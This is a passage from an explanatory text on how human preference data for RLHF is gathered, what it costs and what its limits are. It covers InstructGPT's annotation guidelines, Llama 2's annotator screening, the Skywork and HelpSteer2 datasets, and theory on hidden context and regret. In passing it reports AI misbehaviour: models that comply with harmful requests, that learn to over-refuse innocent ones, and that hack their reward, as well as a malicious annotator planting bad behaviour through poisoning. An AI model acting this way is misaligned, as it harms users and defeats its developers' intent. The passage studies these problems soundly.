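Three years later, OpenAI was training models on prompts from its customers, and the guidelines had to cover whatever they asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. The researchers wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for something dangerous, so somebody had to decide which aims took priority.

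The researchers had annotators put helpfulness first when collecting the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because "this is what we really care about". Training with the evaluation's priorities would have required the researchers to decide when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. The right answer depends on the application, and a model can easily learn to refuse innocent requests as well.

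As an exception to the evaluation order, annotators could prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

Suppose one answer gives the tenant a complete plan but misstates a detail of the law, while the other is correct but too thin to act on. An annotator following the training order would prefer the complete plan. The same annotator following the evaluation order would prefer the thin answer, because this is legal advice and the exception does not apply. Changing the guidelines can therefore reverse a label, much as changing a weight in a formula can, though the formula would show the size of the change.

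We can't measure how far the order of priorities used in training shaped InstructGPT without a second model trained under the other order. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model's greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when this could do harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than its predecessor, GPT-3, at the same size, as one would expect from annotators who put helpfulness first. The training order did not stop the model from becoming more truthful. On tasks where answers should use only the material supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

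The researchers suspect that another guideline made the model hedge on simple questions. They had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. When they asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The guideline was sensible, and the annotators were reasonable to follow it, but the reward model seems to have learned to favor hedging in general.

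In at least one case, people found the quality that the researchers cared about no easier to recognise than to define. Early in the project, annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much guesswork about how customers would use the text. They replaced it with narrower written criteria, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

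They also kept revising the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. This looks a lot like the trial and error of the experts Booth and colleagues surveyed.

### Which people, which prompts, which answers

Ouyang and colleagues also relied on their own judgement when choosing annotators. They gave candidates a screening test and favoured those who agreed with them about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff. They then answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say that the model reflects the preferences of the annotators, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers who supplied the prompts, and they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source.

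Perhaps the particular 40 people mattered less than this suggests. A second group of annotators, who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. However, both groups came from the same companies, and GPT-3 often did not follow the request at all, so even people with quite different values might agree in preferring InstructGPT.

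The prompts determine which differences between answers the reward model can learn. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers who had tried earlier versions, drawn from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues think the model readily accepted false premises because few of the prompts contained them. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state. No guideline had encouraged such answers, but annotators had had few chances to mark them down.

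The developer also decides which model writes the answers that annotators compare. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from the imitation-trained model, with some from later versions. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 project, fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers made no difference on the style tasks. On summaries, annotators preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons to one trained without them about two-thirds of the time. The team cautions that results varied a lot between runs, so chance may explain some of these findings.

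Leike and colleagues presented reward modelling as neutral about ethics, since the same method works with whatever preferences people supply. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this leaves the organisation that builds a product to say which ethics it used and whose preferences it counted. They list questions that developers had mostly not answered in public, including whether paid annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether a comparison about healthcare should count for as much as one about food. The loss treats all comparisons in a dataset alike unless someone gives them different weights.

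### Criteria that nobody wrote down

More recent projects do not necessarily specify more. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the instructions for collecting comparisons tend to leave the criteria underspecified. They do not count how many do so, but their explanation is plausible. People who collect data from expert annotators often feel it is not their place to tell the experts what to value, and they expect the reward model to learn this from the experts' choices.

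Hou and colleagues examined what a model trained on preferences would learn about citations. Using 12,249 comparisons by researchers of AI-written answers to scientific questions, and 169 more from a second dataset, they estimated how much each property of an answer changed its chance of winning, with length and content held fixed. In the larger dataset, citing a wider range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference, while having more citations in total lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects were larger in the smaller dataset, where a wider range of sources raised the chance by 11.7 points and more citations lowered it by 6.5. Annotators there also marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

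These are correlations from the only two datasets that suited the analysis, and the effects in the larger one are small. They may arise, for example, because crowded text is tiring to read or because weak answers use citations as padding. Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on these choices could learn to discourage citations without anyone having decided that it should. Comparisons are attractive mainly because they let developers leave criteria unstated, but developers may then not know what made one answer seem better to the annotators. Hou and colleagues recommend giving annotators written criteria for citations, along with tools that show them the relevant passages of the sources.

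Checking whether annotators agree can miss such problems, because annotators can all misread the task in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Drawing on 132 publications and 10 interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects, they separate several causes of bad labels. An annotator may fail to follow the instructions, the instructions may leave the answer open, or the data may not contain enough information to decide. Sometimes the answer depends on personal values, and sometimes the wrong kind of annotator did the work.

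The causes need different remedies. The researchers in the 2019 project regarded the copied summaries mainly as a failure of data quality and planned to collect comparisons in batches to catch careless annotators sooner. By the definitions of Harvey and colleagues, at least part of the fault lay in the instructions, which stricter checks on annotators would not have fixed. The interviewees worked mostly in law and education, so their experience may not carry over fully to training chatbots, but they describe small decisions that would be easy to overlook in any field. One of them wanted people to judge how clear websites' terms of service were, and had to decide whether to keep the formatting, because keeping it made the text hard to read but removing it lost the bold type.

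### Does this count as progress?

Alignment researchers have argued on internet forums about whether human feedback helps with specifying rewards. One post, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, summarizes the hopeful view that developers, who need a reward function but can't write one by hand, can have the AI learn it. The post's author once found this a fairly good solution, but came to think that it distracts people from the main problems.

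In one exchange, a sceptic argued that learning from human feedback is ordinary reinforcement learning in which a person presses a reward button, and that it leaves open when the person should press it. Animal trainers have long worked this way. Writers on AI risk had used the reward button for at least a decade as a standard example of why it is hard to give a machine the right goal. On this view, human feedback cannot be an advance in specifying rewards, because it doesn't specify what the person should reward.

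Defenders gave two replies. The first was that people who can't write down a reward function may still be able to specify a reward in another way. Rewards learned from people can take more optimisation before something goes wrong than the formulas researchers had used for games, so they are an improvement even if they are not a solution. The second reply came from a researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with citations to web pages. The researcher agreed that everything depends on what people reward, but said that most of the practical work lies in getting people to reward the right thing at scale. WebGPT's annotators had a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that someone checked by hand, and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The researcher estimated that collecting data this carefully, instead of paying people for a few seconds' thought,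 took about a third of the project's effort, or about two thirds when combined with the work on citations, which helped annotators check answers.

The sceptic first said that annotators think for a few seconds, then corrected this to minutes, but still saw them as lightly trained people with a reward button.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts, including that the method itself does not determine what to reward. They disagree about whether leaving that decision to people who have been given instructions makes it easier, and the 2019 experiments suggest that this depends on the task. A few lines of instructions and some examples worked better than the ready-made classifier for cheerful continuations, but a similar amount of instruction led to copying in summaries, where several qualities compete. The WebGPT estimate is one person's recollection of one project, but if it is roughly right,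 deciding what to reward and getting people to reward it was a large part of the work.

### Sorting the problems

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the method's problems by the stage where they arise. They call a problem tractable if better practice could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a different method. Counting their entries gives these totals.

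| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Training the policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training both together | 2 | 0 |

The six problems with the policy can arise even when the reward matches people's judgements exactly, so a developer with a handwritten reward faces most of them too. The other 17 concern getting feedback and learning from it, and include eight of the ten fundamental problems. Several of these also arise with handwritten rewards. An imperfect proxy can lead to reward hacking, as it did with the circling cyclist, and a single reward function cannot represent people who want different things, as in scoring a car journey. Other problems come from the annotators, who get tired, may have been chosen for agreeing with the researchers, and can be misled by an answer that sounds confident. A malicious annotator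 could also deliberately plant bad behaviour.

This count doesn't measure how serious each problem is, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two classes is not sharp. They also credit human feedback with reducing reward hacking compared with handwritten proxies. So although the table cannot establish that comparisons are worse than formulas, it shows that most of the fundamental problems arise before anyone trains the policy.

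Casper and colleagues describe the choice of instructions as "a second layer of arbitrary choice", on top of the choice of annotators, and knew of no public research into its effects. Ouyang and colleagues had called for such research a year earlier. The taxonomy lists the choice of instructions among the tractable problems. That seems fair for the copied summaries. Another line in the guidelines might have helped, but someone would have had to think of it and decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

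## How much preference data is needed, and what does it cost?

Adding a line to the annotation guidelines takes a minute, but it has no effect until annotators apply it to new comparisons. The cost depends on how many comparisons a developer needs, and the published numbers have grown enormously. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, lists the company's own collection next to earlier public datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes the largest collection discussed here, which they used to train reward models that anyone can download.

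| Dataset | Year | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cheerful or descriptive text | 2019 | 5,000 per task |
| OpenAI, first summarising tasks | 2019 | 60,000 per task |
| OpenAI, later summaries | 2020 | 176,625 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 2021 | 13,333 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless dialogue | 2022 | 166,353 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million, from a pool of 40 million |

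The amount of human judgement collected has grown much less than the last row suggests. More than 99% of the pairs in the Skywork pool contain text written by models, and people verified fewer than 500,000 of them. WebGPT's total is small partly because its annotators spent about ten minutes on each comparison. At that pace, 13,333 comparisons take about 2,200 hours, and Llama 2's 1.4 million would take 236,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

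One reason for the growth is that reward models now have to score longer and more varied text. The 2019 reward model for cheerful text scored 24 tokens of fiction for a single quality. Llama 2's reward models had to score conversations that averaged about 800 tokens, on any subject the annotators chose. Their accuracy was still rising with each batch when Meta stopped collecting, at 1.4 million comparisons.

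### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta gave candidate annotators for Llama 2 four tests. The first was a timed test of grammar, reading and writing, and candidates needed 90% on its opening part. The second had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80% of the time. The third had 31 questions that members of the team had already answered, and candidates had to match more than 26 of those answers. For the fourth, candidates wrote their own answers, which Meta graded. As with InstructGPT, this screening meant that the researchers' preferences influenced the data before anyone had made a comparison.

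The successful candidates wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. Meta gave them separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a separate reward model for each. It left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer the safer answer. This amounted to applying a written rule that a safe answer is better than an unsafe one.

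The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added annotators and they became faster. Meta used the comparisons to train better reward models, used those to train better chat models, and then had annotators compare the latest chat models' answers. As with the Atari agents, the reward model stayed accurate only if it kept learning from the latest chat model's answers, so Meta could not buy all its data at the start.

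Collecting comparisons this way also made the later batches harder to learn from. As the chat model improved, its two answers were more often about equally good, and the share of pairs in which annotators rated one answer only "negligibly better" rose sharply. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had rated it negligibly better, where guessing would get 50%. Over the same period, the average conversation in a batch nearly doubled in length, so annotators had more to read for each comparison.

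Meta continued this routine with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons of answers from several newly trained models. Some annotators also edited the better answer, which produced a ranking of three answers. Meta checked the quality of the annotations and used the results to revise its prompts and give annotators feedback.

Developers who buy comparisons from a data company go through a similar cycle on the vendor's schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract that delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches serve partly to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to discard more of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the buyer may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it has little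 confidence in, because vendors book annotators weeks ahead and delays are hard to arrange. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that are never used to train a final model.

### Fewer than twenty annotators

Liu and colleagues used human annotators to find out which existing labels to trust. They gathered comparisons from more than 40 public sources and improved a small part of the pool over eight rounds. In each round, annotators checked some pairs, and the team tested its current reward model on them. For every pair the reward model got wrong, the software fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, the software fetched fewer the more confident the model had been, such as three when the model gave the correct answer a 69% chance of winning. Language models then labelled the fetched pairs, using similar human-checked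 pairs as examples, and the team added the new labels to the training data for the next reward model.

The team filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without checking any by hand. They used two reward models, the best one so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs, and also used language models where a label looked doubtful.

The researchers trained reward models on different versions of the data from the eight rounds to find out what the checking contributed. The scores are averages over several benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better answer.

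| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels as found | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement. With filtering, 290,000 pairs were enough to train an eight-billion-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. The last row of the table suggests that many public labels marked the worse response as the better one. When people checked a sample of the labels that the finished system had reversed, they agreed with 92% of the reversals.

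A smaller experiment tested what annotators needed to be useful. The researchers started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and added preference pairs that people had checked under one of three conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4, a gain small enough to be chance. When they also saw a description, drafted by a language model, of what a good answer to that prompt required, the score rose to 72.1. The full protocol also gave them detailed rules for each kind of task and let them use search engines and language models to check facts and run code. Under that protocol, the score rose to 74.2.

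This counts against the idea that people can simply recognise the better answer. In this experiment, unaided recognition added almost nothing, and most of the gain came with written criteria and tools for checking. However, the experiment covers only one round, and both the benchmarks and the annotation lean towards questions with clear answers. Liu and colleagues prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator could not decide. They acknowledge that making annotators follow set criteria may miss minority preferences. A reward model for a more subjective task, such as writing letters of condolence, would need many of the pairs to which this procedure gives the lowest priority.

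### Scores, choices and reasons

If the quality of a judgement matters this much, developers might do better to ask for something other than a choice between two answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting three kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which answer was better and by how much, from slightly (1) to much (3), and explained why in writing.

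Three to five of the vendor's annotators judged each pair. The researchers took the three most similar judgements, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart and the 22% where they averaged about zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Since most pairs had at least three judges and about a third of pairs were dropped, the annotators made roughly four or more judgements for every pair kept.

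The cleaning raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the researchers had removed the disagreements. But those disagreements would have helped the reward model to set the gap between two scores. The researchers recovered some of this information by asking directly how strong each preference was. Their best loss for comparisons multiplies the usual one by the stated strength m:

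L = −m log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

In the tenant's letter example, the ordinary loss was 0.37. If an annotator called the letter "much better", the loss would rise to 1.11 and the correction to the scores would triple.

Wang and colleagues scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Each score is the model's average percentage correct.

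| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment to the model's parameters | 94.1 |
| Choosing between two answers, no reasons | 90.0 |
| Choosing between two answers, with written reasons | 88.1 |

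Ratings did as well as comparisons, which is surprising given that Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because people were more consistent at them. Comparisons did add some information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. This may be why combining the two worked best. But the same annotators had rated both answers just before comparing them, so the two kinds of judgement were not independent.

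The written reasons made the reward model worse, but reasons may still be useful. Writing a comparison before choosing is harder than giving each answer a number, and the model had fewer than 7,000 free-form examples to learn from. The benchmark is also a weak guide to differences this small. When Liu and colleagues tested the model that had scored 94.1, it scored 93.9 on RewardBench but averaged only 71.6 over seven benchmarks.

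### What does a comparison cost?

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what they pay per comparison, and the public figures are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues estimate that each of their human-checked pairs cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes. Their team produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs, so the total would be $10,000 to $70,000. This understates the true cost because some of the researchers annotated pairs without pay.

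Estimates for Llama 2 are far higher. *llama 2 from meta*, an Interconnects blog post from the time of the release, gives a guess at what the comparisons would have cost at market rates. The corrected post puts the total at about $25 million in one place and more than $8 million in another, or roughly $6 to $18 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons. That is at least eight times Skywork's highest price. Llama 2's annotators also had to write prompts and hold conversations, which may explain some of the difference, but the estimate comes from outside Meta. Lambert gives a figure of about $500,000 for a smaller contract but doesn't say how many comparisons it buys.

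Even small sums matter to academic groups. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start with 1,000 comparisons and create more by slightly altering the numbers that represent each answer inside a language model. This produces more training data from the judgements annotators have already made, but it is unlikely to help with a quality they never had to judge.

The people doing the work have changed too. Annotators for Llama 2 were tested on how carefully they read and wrote. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that AI companies' demand for data has lifted sales at firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. This makes sense if ordinary annotators increasingly think both answers are good when a specialist would see a mistake. Specialists also cost more. If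 Skywork's most expensive pairs were the ones that took five minutes, its annotators cost $8.40 an hour, which is less than most lawyers would accept.

*Feeding the machine*, a feature article circulating in late 2025, says there are no good statistics on what laboratories spend on training data from experts. Investors and industry insiders roughly estimate the total at over $10 billion for the year, most of it from about five companies. That total covers expert data of every kind, and there is no reliable figure for preference comparisons alone. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown, so we can't tell whether spending on human comparisons is rising or falling.

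### Can money replace insight?

Annotation is expensive, but a developer can divide it among many people. Three hundred annotators make about ten times as many comparisons as thirty, and none of them has to understand how the reward model works. Adding people does not help reward design in the same way. If 300 experts instead of 30 had written reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task, they would have produced more good functions and more bad ones, and someone would still have had to identify the good ones. For a task like writing a condolence letter, even 300 experts might not produce a usable reward function.

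This is an advantage of comparisons, but money buys only part of what they require. A few people still have to write the guidelines, choose the tests for annotators and decide which labels to throw away. If those people make a mistake, as OpenAI's researchers did with the summaries that copied their source text, additional annotators will repeat it.

Mistakes in preference data also cost more to correct than mistakes in a specified reward. A designer who finds that a crash penalty is too low can change one number and train again, but a developer who finds that the guidelines should have penalised copying has to change them, retrain the annotators and pay for new comparisons. The developer may have to pay again when the model improves enough to write answers unlike the ones the annotators judged.

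## Do comparisons measure what people want?

Collecting more comparisons improves a reward model only if the choices reflect what people want. A person may have no settled preference between two answers, and different people may want different things. Even a firm choice doesn't show why the person made it or how much it mattered to them. A larger dataset can average out careless or random choices, but it can't resolve disagreements about values or supply information that nobody recorded.

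### Three ratings for one greeting

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. The paper argues that annotators also often answer without having an opinion, and that AI researchers have put much work into combining people's judgements but have rarely checked whether those judgements are preferences.

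They distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but has to give an answer. People assemble a constructed preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording or from day to day. A measurement artefact arises when, for example, an annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, though it may not be fully formed.

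The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example, with the scores one person gave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and an offer of help in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
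| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

These counts don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent and sorted them by their own judgement. Their estimates of how often scores conflict also vary widely. For nearly identical items in PRISM, scores conflict in 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis, but in 55% of about 44,000 pairs in an appendix check.

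The other dataset was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which American annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that, in their view, asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Gaps this large were rarer (5%) for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives.

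The researchers also tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied in random sets of their ratings. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's view of whether it was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

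The headline number is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it seems. Prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are, so an annotator who separates mild requests from serious ones will have more varied ratings, and probably a lower average, than one who rates every prompt as dangerous. The appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators and 11 when they kept only the less consistent half, so some of the flips may come from sampling as few as five people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

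They also concede that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Both datasets contain scores out of 100 rather than comparisons, and someone whose scores drift from day to day may still pick the same answer each time they compare two.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Over 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it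 "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be chance. Some people may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed, rather than to the other answer. Still, nobody was better placed than these participants to know what they wanted, since they were judging answers to their own questions.

An agreement rate of 68% can arise in very different ways. If people have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time, two independent choices agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they instead have firm preferences on 36% of pairs and guess on the rest, the rate is also 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%. Two judgements of each pair aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

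Annotators' reactions to surface wording can do more damage to training than pure guesses. Many annotators may share these reactions, and the reward model will then learn them as preferences. Pure guesses waste money, but over many comparisons they push the gap between two scores towards zero, so they don't teach the reward model anything false.

### Sixty who care a little, forty who care a lot

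Some annotators give consistent judgements and still disagree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, comforting to another and easy to act on to a third. If they have read the guidelines differently, the developer can clarify them. But if they want different things from an answer, a developer who clarifies the guidelines is only telling some of them to set their own preferences aside.

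Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how a reward model handles such disagreements. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's income, or whether they were told to prefer helpful answers or harmless ones. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but deprives poorer users of information they badly need.

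In the example of the tenant's boiler, suppose answer A is short and answer B adds a paragraph on free legal aid. 60% of the tenants comparing them can afford a lawyer and prefer A by 1 unit, while 40% cannot and prefer B by 5 units. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. But if everyone got B instead of A, the majority would lose 1 unit each and the minority would gain 5 units each, an average gain of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units per tenant. A weak KL penalty then enlarges the majority's lead, as with the letter and the rent strike. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving A about 58 times as often as B.

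Suppose most people slightly prefer one answer and the rest strongly prefer the other. The comparisons would be the same if the majority felt strongly and the minority barely cared. No algorithm can distinguish these two populations using only their choices, so none can always find the answer with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general, even for unlimited comparisons.

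If people compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model's scores provably rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. With only two answers, this is a majority vote, but with more, the order of any two can depend on which other answers are included.

Suppose the developer adds answer C, a badly written version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, the majority still likes A best, and the minority likes A least. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The majority could return A to first place by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can therefore gain by misreporting what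 they want. A developer who chooses which model writes the answers may also affect whose preferences prevail, probably without knowing it.

The average isn't obviously the right goal. It lets a small group with very intense preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight. This protects the majority from fanatics, but it also discounts the strong preferences of poor students. Political philosophers have long argued about such trade-offs. In preference-based training, the trade-off depends on the loss function, and a developer who treats disagreement as noise may not notice that they have made a choice.

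Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people's disagreement affects every answer to a similar degree, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings differ when the disagreement is concentrated in particular answers, as with legal aid.

Random errors in people's choices can also help. The tenants in the example always picked the answer they valued more. If they instead made the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the majority, who care only a little, would pick A 73% of the time, and the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. Answer A would then win only 44% of all comparisons, and the reward model would correctly favour B.

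In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how reliable this effect is. They measure an algorithm's distortion, which is the highest average value any policy could give users divided by the average value the trained policy gives them. Distortion depends on s, a number that describes how closely people's choices follow their values. At s = 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers would pick the best 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each person makes only one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average value. The lowest distortion an algorithm can guarantee grows roughly in proportion to s, because people who rarely make mistakes reveal little about how much they care.

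Standard preference-based training has a worse guarantee than this, with a worst case at least about twice as bad for large s. When training must also stay near the starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in most comparisons, much as Wang and colleagues did for people with circular preferences. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning gives the best possible guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much value real users lose. Nash learning would also still pick A if the tenants never made errors.

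Developers could also train reward models for individual users instead of looking for one answer that suits everybody. *PluriHarms* reports that predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus, although its data covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States. A personal reward model could help a language model offer information about legal aid to the tenants who need it. It would be less useful for deciding whether to answer the question about the reactor, because the answer could affect people other than the person asking.

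### Different rewards behind the same choices

A recorded choice also leaves out the reason for it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference tasks so that participants had to reveal it with the mouse as they read. People often skipped the later parts of answers, and those who took longer to read tended to agree less with others. One participant, asked to choose the more helpful answer to a question about flavouring beef patties, lingered on a remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the answer that contained it. The participant may have found the remark funny or the other answer too thin, but a reward model is trained only on the choice.

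Comparisons also don't record how strong a preference is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. They find that choices reveal more about the reward when they contain the errors assumed by the Bradley–Terry model than when they are perfect. But they stress that this depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, as it did in Wang and colleagues' examples with gambles.

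Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. Suppose the cycling agent's designers had penalized it for riding away from the goal exactly as much as they rewarded it for riding closer. The rewards and penalties would cancel over each lap, so the agent would gain nothing by circling. Comparisons of complete rides from the same starting point can't show whether the reward includes these terms, but the best policy is the same either way.

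Other changes to a reward function can reverse the goal without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point on every step until it reaches its destination, so it should hurry. If every step is worth 2 points more, the agent earns 1 point a step for as long as it keeps moving, so it should never arrive. When annotators compare clips of equal length, both clips gain the same number of points, so the difference between them stays the same. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all their tasks last a fixed time.

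Knox and colleagues also question the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car avoiding such a crash but getting scraped. If the reward is −1 for a scrape and −50 for a crash, the first clip has the higher total, 0 against −1, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

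Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward the agent could still earn from that point. The doomed car starts with V = 0 and ends with V = −50, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The other car starts out heading for the wall, where the best it can do is a scrape, so V = −1. It loses 1 point and ends with V = 0, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The probability of choosing a clip then follows the same logistic curve as before, with lower regret in place of higher total reward. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind always determine a reward function with the right best policies, while choices based on total reward may not. Adding 2 points to every step, for example,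 changes which actions the agent should regret.

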